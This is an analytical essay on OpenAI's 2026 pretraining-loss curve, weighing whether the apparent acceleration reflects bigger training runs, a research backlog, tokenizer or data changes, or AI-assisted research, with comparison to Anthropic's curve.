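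The reversal was real, and it supports the view that OpenAI went back to a smaller base model. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, and its base model predicted code about as well as GPT-4's and clearly worse than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's methods had presumably not got worse, so it most likely used less compute for pretraining, though we can't tell from the loss how much it used in later stages.

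The reversal does not show a decline in capability. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Fall in loss | Index | Gain in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | | 127 | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 0 | 142.5 | +15.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 0.028 | 137 | −5.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | −0.026 | 149 | +12 |

At the last two steps, the index fell when the base model improved and rose when it got worse. OpenAI was alternating between a large model with little reinforcement learning and smaller ones with a lot of it. Each series correctly measures one contributor to progress, but a chart of gains in either one shows a reversal at a step where the other improves.

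### How steep was the acceleration of 2026?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a hinge to OpenAI's series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They cautiously left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, since its loss is lower still.

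The curvature of the scale cannot explain this. Under a standard scaling law, the loss is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the floor below which no model can go, and A and α are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage, and the falls in loss get smaller. For example, if the loss starts 0.40 above the floor and that gap shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.040, then 0.036, then 0.032. Steady progress looks like a slowdown. Pachocki says that nobody knows where the floor is for this dataset and expects that, close to it, small falls in loss will mean large advances in ability.

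The data clearly support an acceleration, but the figure of seven is fragile because the loss did not fall steadily before February 2026. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out less than 15 months apart, a pace of at least 0.06 a year. It then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The slope of 0.022 averages this steep drop and long plateau, and the pace of 2026 looks far less unusual when compared with the drop than with the plateau.

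The ratio also depends on which models an analyst treats as the frontier. OpenAI had reached a loss of about 0.76 by its November post. The next table shows two alternatives for the intermediate point between GPT-4 and that figure, each using a different model from the spring of 2025.

| Model in the middle | Fall a year from GPT-4 | Fall a year to 0.76 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (0.876) | 0.017 | 0.067 | about 4 |
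| o3 (0.902) | 0.004 | 0.089 | about 20 |

The model at 0.76 may have been ready some months before the post, which would raise the second pace in both rows. GPT-4.5 is the right choice for tracking the best base model OpenAI could build, and o3 is the right choice for tracking the base models most of its products used. A chart of only record-setting models would keep GPT-4.5 and show a plateau of about a year instead of a reversal.

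An ordinary significance test would not help much, because the measurement noise is so small that almost any two slopes differ significantly. The variation that matters comes from a few decisions about model size. These act like large shocks that may or may not last, and a sample of 13 models includes too few of them to estimate how often they occur.

### Tokenizers and test data

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, worried that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses account for the change. If the new tokenizer needs 4% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.95 instead of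 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement of over 0.04.

This could account for part of the plateau after GPT-4, and so for part of the ratio of seven. It can't account for the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Even then, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 15% more tokens to produce a fall from 0.876 to 0.76 without any improvement.

Differences in training data are a more serious concern. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset because they had trained them on different data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose loss on code would be a poor guide to their general ability. The problem also affects later models if OpenAI has raised the share of code in its training data, which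 is likely because it sells coding agents. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains.

The held-out code might also have leaked into the training data, through copies or through newer code based on it. A result from Microsoft makes leakage less likely to be the full explanation. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's and well below GPT-4.5's. Unless Microsoft's training data also contained the held-out code, a model can reach the losses of 2026 without leakage. However, this is only one model, and its loss doesn't show when the pace changed.

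### Delayed work or help from AI

Even if the acceleration is real, it may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, leaving time for another large training run of three to four months. Fixing the old problems, applying the accumulated research and using the spare compute would produce a steep fall without the underlying rate of discovery increasing. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

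The timing of the compute fits. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written before these models existed, predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company would be complete, including OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas.

On this reading, the plateau and the steep fall should be treated as one period, and splitting the series between them creates a base effect that exaggerates the change. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is a quarter of METR's recent slope and nearly twice METR's earlier one.

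The other possibility, that AI has begun to speed up its own development, is a poor explanation for why the fall in loss began. The loss curve bends in February, and pretraining for a model released in March must have started in 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Most of that improvement came after the bend, though AI assistance may have helped to keep the loss falling later in the year.

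Direct tests also suggest that agents were not yet contributing much to pretraining. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while METR estimates that human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise. The agents started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains remained, and newer models may do better.

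OpenAI's own explanation is close to gw's. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, but adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. A company that wants to reassure the public has some reason to play down automation, but that motive fits poorly with the same post's warning that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

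The mix of causes may be different at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR judged that AI research assistance probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration in capabilities. METR also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The assessment concerns finished models at another company, so it can't establish what happened to OpenAI's base models in February.

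### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, in reply to Pachocki, and it also falls over time. Its levels are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the companies use different test data and tokenizers, but the flat stretches are informative. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. These models came out between June 2024 and February 2025, during OpenAI's plateau.

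Both companies were getting large gains from reinforcement learning, which the loss of a base model does not measure, so an analyst with only the two loss curves might have wrongly announced that AI progress had stalled across the industry. The curves agree because the companies made a similar choice about where to focus their effort. Their agreement is not evidence of a common limit on pretraining, as the losses of 2026 have since confirmed.

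### Data that would separate the readings

Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful single addition. If the 2026 models lie on the same loss-versus-compute curve as earlier models, larger training runs explain the acceleration, but if they lie below it, OpenAI's methods or data improved. Dating each model by the start and end of its pretraining would then show whether the improvements arrived together after a long delay.

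Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte, which takes the tokenizer out of the comparison:

bits per byte = L × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

A second held-out dataset would test for a change in the training mix. If the loss on ordinary prose, or on other companies' recent code, bends in February 2026 as sharply as the loss on OpenAI's code, the acceleration is not specific to one kind of text. OpenAI could measure AI's contribution by recording which design changes came from agents and retraining small models without those changes.

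Future losses will also help decide between the readings, which imply different forecasts. From 0.76 in November 2026, the loss would reach 0.70 around April 2027 at METR's recent slope, in the spring of 2028 at the average pace since GPT-4, and in the summer of 2029 at the slope before February 2026. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI assistance is becoming the main cause, the fall should continue or steepen, unless the loss is near its floor.

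Deliberate delays will complicate that test. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic has put off its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its security and alignment work first. It notes that outsiders can't verify either date. At OpenAI's recent slope, six weeks corresponds to a change of about 0.018, two thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they can monitor their models better. A company that kept to such a limit would produce a flat series. Kaplan warns that developers could game a loss limit, and that it could push them towards more reinforcement learning, so capability might keep rising during the plateau.
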